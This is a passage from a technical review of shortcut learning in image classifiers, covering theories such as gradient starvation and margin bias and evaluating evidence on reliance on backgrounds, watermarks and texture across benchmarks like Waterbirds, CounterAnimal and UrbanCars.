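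Pezeshki and colleagues propose a remedy called spectral decoupling, which adds a penalty for large outputs. This keeps the model from becoming very confident about any example, so the gradients don't fade as much. They tested it on coloured digits whose colour usually matched the label in training but only 10% of the time in the test. Ordinary training scored 23.7% on the test and spectral decoupling scored 68.4%. Random errors in the labels limited any method to 75%. With the penalty, the network learned the shapes as well as the colour, which it still followed when there was no digit in the picture. The 68.4% is probably optimistic, because the researchers used the test conditions to tune every method they compared.

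### Skewed data and large margins

Suppose now that the core feature is easy to use. The animal's outline always determines the label, a straight boundary is enough to separate the classes, and the grass is sometimes misleading. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) ask why even linear classifiers use the background in tasks like this. With just four data points, one for each pairing of cow or camel with grass or sand, the classifier that leaves the widest gap between the classes gives the background no weight. But when a two-valued cue was added to handwritten digits, this kind of classifier became less accurate on digits with the cue reversed as the correlation between cue and label in training increased.

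Nagarajan and colleagues trace the problem to two kinds of imbalance, or skew. One is geometric skew, which arises because real outlines vary, so classifying more photographs by outline generally takes larger weights. In the collection of a thousand photographs, a classifier can use the background for the 950 typical ones and rely on outlines mainly for the 50 exceptions. This can take smaller weights overall than classifying all thousand by outline, and gradient descent tends towards small weights.

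Statistical skew comes from the number of examples in each group, and it matters because training is finite. Suppose the outline always indicates the correct label, grass does so 90% of the time, and both signals have a size of 1. In the logistic model, grass's contribution levels off at about 1.1. The outline's contribution keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of training time, measured as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Grass still contributes a tenth as much as the outline after about 100,000 units of training time, and a twentieth as much after about 6 billion. The model classifies every clear photograph correctly throughout, but it can still misclassify a cow with a barely visible outline because of the ground it stands on.

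Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, attribute shortcut learning to training's preference for large margins. The margin of an example is yf, the label times the model's output. It is positive when the answer is right and grows as the model becomes more confident in that answer. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input was a core feature that was always right, another was a cue that was right 90% of the time and ten times as large, and the other 298 were noise. The model classified all the training examples correctly. In a test where the cue was right only 10% of the time, it scored below 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

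This case is an exception to the rule that a linear model loses its head start. Because the core feature separates the training examples perfectly, the loss has no minimum and the weights can keep growing. Their direction approaches that of the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. A weight of 0.1 on the large cue adds as much margin as a weight of 1 on the core feature, so a feature's size again affects how much the model relies on it. The model still had to fit the training examples where the cue was wrong, and it did so partly with the noise inputs. On new examples where the cue was wrong, it was right only about 30% of the time.

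Puli and colleagues prove that training can prefer a shortcut to a better feature even when a model has fewer weights than training examples. To prevent this, they propose a loss that penalises margins that are too large as well as those that are too small. In their linear setting, a classifier that gives every training example the same margin must be using only the core feature.

### Telling the accounts apart

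These accounts overlap, but each suggests a different way to weaken a shortcut.

| Account | What should weaken the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Availability | Making the cue smaller or harder to extract without changing how often it is right |
| Simplicity bias | Giving the core feature a simpler boundary, even if the cue stays as large as before |
| Gradient starvation | Limiting confidence, so that the model learns the core feature alongside the cue |
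| Geometric skew | Making the core feature more uniform, so that fitting more examples doesn't take larger weights |
| Statistical skew | Evening out the groups, or training for much longer |
| Large margins | Using a loss that favours equal margins, without changing the data |

The coloured-digit result supports the starvation and margin accounts about equally, because a penalty on large outputs also limits margins. The circle-and-square experiment isolates availability better, since only the areas of the shapes changed.

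*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) presents evidence that margins only partly explain why training prefers shortcuts. The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, describes how much a small training step on one input changes the output for another. Its eigenfunctions are patterns over the inputs that a very wide network learns at separate rates. With squared-error loss, the remaining error along each pattern shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, λ is the pattern's eigenvalue and t is training time, so the network learns the patterns with the largest eigenvalues first.

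Lim and colleagues show that when a linear network is trained on data that fall into clusters, larger clusters produce larger eigenvalues. When most examples contain the cue, the network therefore learns the patterns linked to the cue first. These patterns can also keep more influence after training, depending on how much the examples vary within each cluster. Suppose one cluster holds 47.5% of the examples and another holds 2.5%, with centres of length 1 in perpendicular directions. Their formula gives the larger cluster's direction about 13 times the weight of the smaller one's if the variance within clusters is 1, but only about 1.4 times the weight if the variance is 0.01.

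A very strong penalty on large outputs did not remove this imbalance. It moved the solution towards the one that squared-error training gives, which still favours the cue. This is good evidence that large margins are not the only cause, at least in linear networks. It also casts doubt on the small-variance assumption in the theory of Hermann and colleagues.

The two theories measure different things, which is why linear networks are unbiased according to one and prone to shortcuts according to the other. Hermann and colleagues ask whether a model uses the cue more than the optimal classifier does. In the analysis by Lim and colleagues, even the best linear fit to the data uses the cue.

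Lim and colleagues also tested a ResNet-18 on birds and celebrity faces, and the shortcut labels aligned more closely with the leading patterns than the true labels did. This evidence is weaker because they chose the shortcut labels by looking at the network's predictions, so the labels were bound to resemble something the network learns easily.

### How much exposure does it take?

If the features that a network learns first shape what it learns later, making a cue unreliable early in training should make the network rely on it less. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, using photographs of ten kinds of object. They overlaid each photograph with one of ten textures and varied how often the texture matched the object. They then tested the networks on photographs with the wrong texture.

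Networks trained with textures that matched only 10% of the time, which is chance, named the object correctly in 30.5% of these conflicting photographs, compared with 8.8% for networks trained with textures that matched 75% of the time. When the first group was then trained on data with highly predictive textures, its accuracy fell to 4.7% after one pass and to zero after 48, so the textures have to stay unreliable throughout training for the benefit to last. Degrading the images did not help either if the texture still predicted the label.

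A cue can also affect a model's predictions when it is extremely rare in the training data. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class. After training, they added the same pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than 10 percentage points. With their strongest pattern, random noise covering the whole image, one to three training images with the pattern among 50,000 or more were enough to raise this count significantly. Small patches in a corner generally had less effect.

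Natural cues required more examples and worked less consistently. Yang and colleagues removed all photographs with a certain setting, such as autumn, from a training set, then put back a few that showed a single kind of object. Putting back ten photographs significantly increased mistaken predictions of that object in five of nine trials.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a cue wins because most of the data contain it. The first-step formula suggests a partial explanation. If a cue of size a appears in a fraction q of the examples, all from one class, its initial contribution is proportional to q × a², so a cue's large size can partly make up for its rarity. But a 10-point rise in a probability does not show that the model relies on the cue for most decisions. Accuracy on unmarked images barely changed, so an ordinary test would not reveal the problem. Accuracy on marked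 images fell further once the training data included roughly 10 to 100 marked examples.

### Does the network learn the core feature at all?

A model that relies on grass to identify cows may never have learned to recognise a cow's outline, or it may have learned to recognise it but given it too little weight in the final decision. In the first case, fixing the model means changing how it learns its features, while in the second a small adjustment to how it weights them could be enough.

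Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson take the second view in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They retrain only the last layer of a trained network, which combines the network's internal features into an answer, on data in which the cue is no longer correlated with the label. This can work only if the earlier layers already represent the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) point out in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that this assumption had lacked a theoretical justification.

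LaBonte and Muthukumar's own theorem describes a case where it fails. Every input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number predicts the label by itself, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the cue, and it matches the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The other numbers are noise. The theorem covers a two-layer ReLU network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a fresh batch of examples.

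Training goes through three phases:

1. The signs of the weights in the two layers quickly line up so that every unit pushes the answer in the direction of the cue.
2. The weights for the cue grow exponentially. The XOR weights can also grow by a constant factor per step, but an extra term that gets the cue's growth going is larger by a factor of about √d.
3. The network becomes confident on the examples where the cue is right. Their gradients shrink, and the XOR weights almost stop growing.

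As d increases, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the cue is right and 0% on the exceptions. This happens even when there is enough data for the network to learn XOR if the cue were absent. The third phase closely resembles gradient starvation, but this proof covers a nonlinear network instead of the usual linear simplification.

The theorem requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as d grows, and the outcome can differ if the share stays constant. The cue's weights stop growing when the network's confidence in the cue matches the cue's reliability. For a cue that is right 95% of the time, this happens at a margin of log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. If the weights overshoot this point, errors on the exceptions push them back down, which gives the XOR weights room to grow. In simulations with 100 inputs and enough exceptions, several units picked up XOR after about 500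 steps, while others kept the cue. LaBonte and Muthukumar take this as support for last-layer retraining, which could then work by giving more weight to the units that compute XOR.

So the two positions are compatible, and whether the network learns the core feature depends on how rare the exceptions are and how long training lasts. In an idealised calculation for a single unit, the XOR weights grow at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) × log((1 − λ)/λ). They grow about 3 times more slowly when the cue is 99% reliable than when it is 95% reliable, and about 20 times more slowly at 99.9%. Someone who stops training early could conclude that the network never learns the core feature, when it would have learned it later.

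Some of the experiments that seem to support the first view don't show what the network has learned internally. Shah and colleagues found that complex features had no effect on their networks' outputs, but an inner layer could still represent a feature that the last layer gives no weight. Park and colleagues show that a final classifier can leave useful information unused. They fitted simple classifiers to seven fixed representations, most of them from pretrained networks. With the same representations, the classifiers named the object correctly in 56.9% of conflicting photographs when the textures were uninformative, but in only 11.4% when the textures were perfectly predictive. However, most of those networks had learned from other data, without the planted textures, so the result doesn't show that a network trained from the start with a strong cue would learn to represent the objects equally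 well.

Retraining the last layer on balanced data is a reasonable way to check a particular network. If accuracy on the exceptions rises, the earlier layers contained usable information about the core feature. Training may not have put it there, since a simple classifier can often extract some of it from raw pixels or an untrained network. Running the same test on an untrained copy would show how much training added.

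## How much do image classifiers rely on the background?

Experiments with deliberately added cues show that a network can rely more on a cue than on the object it is supposed to recognise. It is less clear how much classifiers rely on the backgrounds of ordinary photographs, and the best-known evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests.

### Cows and camera traps

The example of the cow on the beach comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, van Horn and Perona, 2018). The paper shows the five most confident tags that ClarifAI, a commercial image-tagging service, gave each of three photographs of cows. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the first tag was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the tags included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal. For the third photograph, also taken by the water, the closest tag was "mammal". Three photographs can't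 show how often the service fails. "Beach" is also a correct tag for the second photograph, and "cow" may have ranked just below the five tags shown.

The paper's main experiment uses camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take pictures when something warm or moving passes. Each camera's background hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the scene. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest, with 15 classes such as coyote and bobcat. They trained a network on pictures taken on even days at ten locations, then tested it on pictures taken on odd days at the same ten locations and on pictures from nine locations not used in training. They used pictures from the remaining location to decide when to stop training.

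| What the network received | Error at seen locations | Error at unseen locations | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 19.06% | 41.04% | 22.0 points (2.2 times) |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.4 points (2.4 times) |

The background could act as a shortcut here, as the hospital does in chest X-rays. Each location has its own mix of species, so a network can use the background to predict the animal. The two test sets had a similar overall mix of species, so harder species in one set probably don't explain the gap.

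Cropping the images halved the gap in error between familiar and unfamiliar locations, measured in percentage points, which fits the idea that the background was part of the problem. But cropping also meant the network no longer had to find a small animal in a large picture, which may have helped more at unfamiliar locations. The remaining gap is hard to attribute to the background, because cropping removed most of it. In relative terms, the error rose slightly more from familiar to unfamiliar locations on the crops than on the full images.

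Several things could explain the rest. An image cropped to a coyote still contains some ground. The cameras differ in angle, distance and lighting, and some use infrared while others use a white flash. Photographs taken a day apart by one camera may also show the same individual animals, which would make the test at seen locations unusually easy. The two failures on crops that Beery and colleagues illustrate don't look like background errors. The network classified one bobcat as a cat in three consecutive frames, and another, in an unfamiliar pose, as a raccoon.

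Finding the animals was much less of a problem than naming them. A detector, which draws boxes around animals, scored about 77% on a standard measure of precision at seen locations and about 71% at unseen ones. When it could also use neighbouring frames, it scored about 85% at both.

In *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026), a version of CLIP adapted to African camera-trap images correctly classified 84.77% of African images but only 16.17% of the American images from Beery and colleagues. The species differ between the continents as well as the scenery, so this drop is poor evidence of how much the model relies on the background.

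### Swapping the background

To isolate the effect of the background, researchers have to change it and leave the object alone. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, did this with ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad classes such as dog, insect and fish. Their main test has four steps:

1. Cut the object out of its photograph.
2. Paste it onto a background from another photograph of the same class, and measure the model's accuracy.
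3. Paste it onto a background from a random class, and measure the accuracy again.
4. Subtract the second accuracy from the first.

The second step is needed because cutting and pasting itself makes a picture harder to recognise. A ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, trained on ImageNet scored 96.2% on the original photographs, 82.3% with other backgrounds of the same class, and 76.3% with backgrounds of random classes. Of the total drop of about 20 points, 6 come from losing the link between background and class.

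This gap was 6 to 14 points for the models trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 for those trained only on photographs from the nine classes. For the ResNet-50, it was 6.0 points with ImageNet training and 14.3 with nine-class training. Xiao and colleagues could not explain the difference. In preliminary tests, neither ImageNet's finer classes nor its larger number of photographs seemed to be responsible.

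In the same study, networks trained on backgrounds alone classified 40% to 50% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Backgrounds therefore contain a lot of information about the class, but a network trained on whole photographs may not use all of it. For about 35% of photographs, a network classified the original correctly but failed when the object was pasted onto a random background. Classifying these photographs seemed to require the original background, but 35% is probably too high because the comparison doesn't control for errors caused by the pasting itself.

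For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a network predict the background's class. This is a worst case over many backgrounds. The most effective insect backgrounds made the network classify up to 52% of other objects as insects, but few backgrounds were that effective. Some classes are also far more vulnerable than the average. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), adding noise to the backgrounds of selected photographs of loggerhead turtles cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 96.9% to 23.1%.

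Training on random backgrounds made a network 17.3 percentage points more accurate on images with random backgrounds, but less accurate on the original photographs. Backgrounds in ordinary photographs help identify the object, so a model that ignores them loses useful information. More accurate models made better use of informative backgrounds and also performed better when the background was misleading.

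The Waterbirds dataset, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019, consists of cut-out birds pasted onto scenes of land or water, with a deliberate correlation between bird and background. About 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them, according to *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (2024). The dataset therefore tests how readily a network picks up a strong correlation, but it doesn't measure how common such correlations are in ordinary photographs.

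In *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026), a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.1% after ordinary training on Waterbirds. Retraining only the last layer, Kirichenko et al.'s method, raised this to 92.2%. The network evidently had most of the features it needed to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

### Photographs from the web

CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of captioned web images, so it can be tested on Waterbirds without training on that dataset. Any reliance on the background then comes from the web data. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds over water and 70.1% over land. It recognised 99.1% of landbirds over land and 90.5% over water.

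Results vary between versions of CLIP. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a worst-group accuracy of 72.9% for a version built around a ResNet-50 and 83.6% for a larger one. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP was more robust to spurious visual cues than linear classifiers, and that larger versions did better. It also found that CLIP did significantly worse when class names were ambiguous or the images contained writing.

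CounterAnimal, a benchmark from 2024, contains unedited photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, a website for sightings of plants and animals. One set of photographs shows each animal against a common background, such as a polar bear on snow, and the other shows it against an uncommon one, such as a polar bear on dirt. In the tests by Rubinstein and colleagues, a large version of CLIP was 15.0 percentage points less accurate on the set with uncommon backgrounds than on the other set.

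The trouble is that these are different photographs of different animals, so the two sets may differ in more than their backgrounds. Rubinstein and colleagues checked this by using a segmentation program, which outlines the objects in an image, to separate the animal from its surroundings. If the background were the whole explanation, the gap should vanish once it was gone. They tried two methods:

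- AlphaCLIP, a variant of CLIP, takes an outline of the animal as an extra input. Its gap fell from 17.0 to 15.2 points.
- For ordinary CLIP, they replaced everything outside the animal with grey and cropped the picture. Its gap fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points.

The second result is more informative, because AlphaCLIP still receives the whole picture and the outline only marks where the animal is. By this measure, the background accounts for about 6.5 of the 15 points. This may be an overestimate, since cropping also makes the animal larger. The remaining 8.5 points suggest that the animals in the uncommon set are harder to recognise.

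Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, raise a different objection. They looked at what drove each of CLIP's mistakes:

1. Group the small patches of an image into clusters with similar content.
2. Block one cluster at a time, and measure how much worse the image then matches the label CLIP chose.
3. Compare the clusters that matter most with an outline of the animal.
4. Count the mistake as background-driven if those clusters lie mostly outside the outline.

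By this count, the background caused 6.23% of CLIP's mistakes in the common set and 7.26% in the uncommon set. CLIP got 32.1% of the common photographs wrong and 46.6% of the uncommon ones, so the background caused mistakes on about 2.0% of the common photographs and 3.4% of the uncommon ones. That increase accounts for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rates. Most mistakes were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

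This method probably underestimates the background's effect. Suppose a jaguar's spots match "jaguar" and "cheetah" almost equally well, and the grassland behind it leads the model to choose "cheetah". The spots would still contribute most to the answer, so the method would count this as a confusion between similar animals. The grey-background test would detect the background's effect. This makes it unsurprising that the first method attributes about a tenth of the gap to the background and the grey-background test a little over 40%, even apart from their using different versions of CLIP.

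According to Agarwal and colleagues, the benchmark's makers used CLIP's own accuracy to divide the photographs into easy and hard sets, so some of CLIP's accuracy gap between the sets comes from how they were chosen.

A stricter use of CounterAnimal avoids part of this difficulty. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* describes training a classifier to distinguish two similar animals, such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens, using photographs in which each animal always appears on one kind of background. In most of the test photographs, the backgrounds are swapped. Accuracy on the swapped photographs would fall far below 50% if the classifier relied on the background, but it should not fall that far just because the photographs were harder.

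### The same object in twenty places

Agarwal and colleagues built a benchmark, COVAR, so they could change one factor at a time. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. They then varied the object's size, the viewpoint, the rotation and other properties of these 33,000 images, for a total of 396,000.

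Changing only the background of photographs lowered a mid-sized CLIP model's accuracy by about 24 points on average. Accuracy barely fell for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others. This test had no control like the same-class backgrounds in ImageNet-9, so some of the drop may come from the editing.

The size of the object turned out to matter a great deal. The table gives the range across 18 CLIP-style models.

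| Images | Accuracy | Share of mistakes driven by the background |
|---|---|---|
| New background | 48–65% | 14–36% |
| New background, different viewpoint | 22–37% | 14–35% |
| New background, different object size | 22–39% | 28–51% |

Showing the object from a new viewpoint lowered accuracy about as much as changing its size, but only the size change made background-driven mistakes much more common. For OpenAI's mid-sized model, these mistakes rose from about 7% of all images to about 25%. This fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks favour cues that cover a larger area, because the background fills more of the picture when the object shrinks.

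Larger models were generally more accurate, but the background still caused about 33% of mistakes on the resized objects for ViT-bigG, one of the largest models tested. Dividing the image into smaller patches seemed to reduce this share. Among models trained on DataComp, it was 30.5% with patches 16 pixels wide and 50.7% with patches 32 pixels wide.

Agarwal and colleagues' results don't consistently support their claim that carefully selected training data, such as DataComp, also reduces reliance on the background. With 32-pixel patches, the DataComp model did worse than OpenAI's (50.7% against 38.2%), and with a larger architecture the two were equal at about 30%.

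Multimodal language models, which answer questions about images, may behave differently from CLIP. Rubinstein and colleagues report that four of these models scored between 52.9% and 73.3% on part of ImageNet-D, a set of computer-generated images with unusual backgrounds. LLaVA 1.5 scored highest. Ordinary CLIP scored 17.6%, which rose to 60.4% when a program picked out the object and replaced the rest with grey. On these images, unlike in CounterAnimal, removing the background prevents many of CLIP's errors.

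LLaVA 1.5 dates from 2023, and far stronger models have since replaced it, so these scores are a poor guide to current systems. Newer benchmarks don't necessarily use newer models. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) uses Waterbirds and CounterAnimal to study CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, all released by 2023.

### When several cues coincide

The background is usually only one of several cues in a photograph. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced a dataset called UrbanCars to study what happens when there are two. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each car appears in front of an urban or country scene, with an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow beside it. In training, the scene matches the car in 95% of the pictures. The object also matches in 95%, independently of whether the scene does, so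 both match in 90.25% of the pictures and neither matches in only 0.25%.

The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a network lost when one or both cues were misleading. "Worst-group training" is the method of Sagawa and colleagues, which needs labels for the cues.

| Training method | Accuracy on the training mix | Loss, misleading scene | Loss, misleading object | Loss, both misleading |
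|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Worst-group training, both cues labelled | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Worst-group training, only scene labelled | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Worst-group training, only object labelled | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |

When Li and colleagues labelled only the scene, the network relied less on it but lost more than twice as much accuracy when the object was misleading. Labelling only the object had the reverse effect. They called this a Whac-A-Mole dilemma, after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

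Alavi explains this with a linear model in which the cues are independent. Each cue has a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is how often the cue is right. A cue that is right 95% of the time has a weight of about 2.9. If the shape of the car is right 88% of the time, its weight is about 2.0. The model is right whenever the cues for the correct answer have more total weight than the cues against it.

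| Situation | Model uses both cues | Model ignores the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Only the object misleads | 2.0 + 2.9 − 2.9 = 2.0 (right) | 2.0 − 2.9 = −0.9 (wrong) |
| Both cues mislead | 2.0 − 2.9 − 2.9 = −3.8 (wrong) | 2.0 − 2.9 = −0.9 (wrong) |

The scene had been cancelling out the misleading object. Once the model ignores the scene, it starts to fail on pictures it used to get right, even if it relies on the object no more than before. The hardest case still gets closer to a right answer, and Alavi proves that in this model, ignoring another cue never lowers worst-group accuracy. In the UrbanCars results, each partial fix also reduced the loss when both cues were misleading.

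The explanation also held for pictures of birds. Alavi added a faint watermark to a version of Waterbirds, so that both the background and the watermark predicted the label. Training on random backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomising both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

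When an image contains many cues, they can also mask one another's effects. Alavi planted eight cues in pictures of cats and dogs, and changing one of them rarely changed the network's answer because the others outweighed it. In three of five runs, testing only for changed answers revealed no shortcut.

Some methods try to work without labels by guessing which pictures contain a misleading cue. One of them, Just Train Twice, trains a first network briefly and then gives more weight to the pictures that network got wrong. On UrbanCars, the result depended on how long the first network trained. After one pass through the data, its answers matched the scene 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6% of the time. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. The network learned the scene first, probably because the scene is the larger cue.

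When the first network was trained for one pass, the final network lost 8.1 points to a misleading scene and 13.3 to a misleading object. When the first network was trained for two passes, the losses were 23.3 and 5.3 points. Li and colleagues reduced the losses to 2.1 and 2.7 points, and to 5.9 when both cues were misleading, by training a separate last layer for each kind of altered picture and combining the layers' answers. This method requires knowing which cues to alter.

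### The watermark on the cartons

UrbanCars is artificial, but Li and colleagues also found an accidental cue in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons (cardboard boxes) have a Chinese watermark across the middle, often with the name of a carton factory. None of the carton pictures in the validation set, the pictures held out for testing, has one. A ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of those cartons, compared with 76% of pictures across all classes.

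They then put a similar watermark on every picture in the validation set. The ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average drop across all the models they tested was 10.7 points. The carton shortcut explains only part of the ResNet-50's 26.7-point fall, because the average probability it gave to "carton" rose by just 7.6 points. A watermark across the centre also covers part of the object, which would make any picture harder to recognise.

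The results on cartons are better evidence, because covering part of a carton with a watermark should not make it easier to recognise. Adding the watermark raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons by 40 points and that of CLIP models by 12 to 16 points. The CLIP models may well have improved because of their training data, since images of cartons in LAION often have watermarks too.

Evidence that reducing reliance on one cue increases reliance on another is weaker on ImageNet than on UrbanCars. Training on altered backgrounds and training on altered textures each increased the watermark's effect on cartons from 30 to 36 percentage points. But ImageNet's validation set has only 50 pictures per class, so the increase amounts to three pictures. Training with random watermarks barely changed the background gap, which went from 5.19 to 5.34 points.

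SWAG, a model pretrained on 3.6 billion images, showed a larger trade-off. When the researchers trained only a new last layer for ImageNet, the watermark's effect on cartons was smaller than in a standard network of the same design (18 points versus 26), but the background gap was almost twice as large (10.4 versus 5.4). Fine-tuning the whole network reduced the background gap to 4.4. How developers adapt a pretrained model can therefore matter as much as what it learned in pretraining.

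*MiMu* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines backgrounds and watermarks in ImageNet-9. The researchers trained a large image network separately on five versions of the pictures: the objects alone, the objects with their backgrounds, with watermarks, with both, and with backgrounds and two watermarks. The watermarks varied in size, font and position, whereas UrbanCars uses a fixed layout. On pictures with mismatched cues, the network trained on objects alone did best and the one trained with backgrounds did worst. Networks trained with both cues usually performed better than the worse of the two single-cue networks but not as well as the better one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the background is a strong shortcut and the watermark a weak one.

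Their main results don't fit this ranking very well. A standard network trained on watermarked pictures scored 98.0% on a same-distribution test, 77.1% with random backgrounds and 73.6% with random watermarks, so randomizing the supposedly weak cue lowered accuracy more. One possible reason is that the researchers gave each class its own watermarks, whereas natural backgrounds overlap between classes. A cue's strength may depend on how reliable it is in a particular dataset.

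One training method penalises confident mistakes and hides random parts of the image from the network's attention, so nobody has to identify the spurious cues in advance. It raised accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on images with random backgrounds, 6.8 with random watermarks and 4.5 with both. The experiment found no trade-off between the two cues, but even the improved network got about a fifth of the altered pictures wrong.

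## Do networks use texture and spatial frequency in place of shape?

Backgrounds and watermarks lie outside the object, so most people agree that a classifier shouldn't depend on them. Texture is a harder case, because an elephant's skin is part of the elephant. Recognising elephants by their skin is a shortcut only if people wanted the network to go by shape. They usually do, if only because they expect it to recognise a drawing or statue of an elephant as well.

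### A cat with elephant skin

Many researchers used to assume that convolutional networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole objects. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, proposed instead that texture matters more to these networks than overall shape. One reason was that networks restricted to small patches of an image could still do well on ImageNet. They tested the idea with pictures in which the two cues disagree:

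1. Take a photograph of one class, such as a cat, and a texture from another, such as elephant skin.
2. Use a style-transfer program to repaint the cat with the elephant's texture, keeping its outline.
3. Ask people and networks which of 16 categories the picture shows.
4. Discard answers that match neither cue, and calculate the share of the remaining answers that match the shape.

A ResNet-50 gave the cat with elephant skin a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant. Across all the pictures, people went by shape in about 96% of the answers that counted, while the networks did so in only 17.2% to 42.9%, according to The Register (2019). The article quotes Geirhos as saying that networks learn "the easiest associations possible". Their reliance on texture fits the availability account, since a texture repeats across an object's surface and even a small patch is enough to recognise it.

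Training data can change a network's preference for texture over shape. When Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in random artistic styles, which made texture useless as a cue, its share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81%. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2020) found that data augmentation (random changes to the training pictures) had a much larger effect than architecture. Developers commonly train on random crops, which can cut off an outline but leave the texture intact. Networks trained with colour distortion, noise, blur and milder cropping classified by shape most of the time. Even networks that classified by texture had information about shape in their inner layers.

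By contrast, Kayyam (2026) argues in *CNNs Don't See Shape* that the bias comes from the architecture of purely feed-forward convolutional networks, and that more data or augmentation will not fix it. This is hard to reconcile with the retraining results if "bias" means the score on the cue-conflict test. The claim is more plausible if it is about overall shape, because a network can choose the label that matches a cat's outline by recognising just an ear.

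### What the shape score leaves out

The cue-conflict score is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how well a network recognises either cue. Suppose one network names the shape in 20 of 100 pictures and the texture in 10, while another names the shape in 60 and the texture in 40. The first scores 67% for shape and the second 60%, although the second recognises three times as many shapes.

Real results show the same problem. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) describes tests with computer-generated objects that carry the texture of something else. When the pictures showed only the outer contour and the substituted texture, five leading networks named the shape correctly in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%. The ratio gives these networks a score of about 56%, slightly in favour of shape. People named the shape correctly in 87% of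 trials and the texture in 56%, which would give them a score of 61%. The two scores are close even though people recognised the shape far more often. The tasks were not identical, since the researchers told people which cue to name, but the networks' rates for shape and texture add up to only 62%, still below people's rate for shape alone.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) makes a similar criticism and proposes an absolute score. Its test uses pairs of pictures built from the same small pieces, arranged differently to show two different objects. A model gets credit only if it names both. Because the pieces are the same, a model can't name both objects just by recognising the pieces one by one.

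Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppress shape, texture or colour in a picture instead of making these cues conflict, and measure how much people and networks depend on the suppressed cue. They conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the form of small parts, and are not inherently biased towards texture. Newer architectures and training methods reduce this reliance considerably. Models for medical images rely more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images rely more on texture.

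*Hierarchical abstraction drives human-like 3-D shape processing in deep learning models* describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues that separates local shape from overall shape. They added tiny serrations to the edges of silhouettes that networks had classified correctly. The networks' accuracy fell below chance, while people had no trouble. The serrations barely change the overall form but alter every short stretch of the contour, so the networks had probably been relying on those short stretches.

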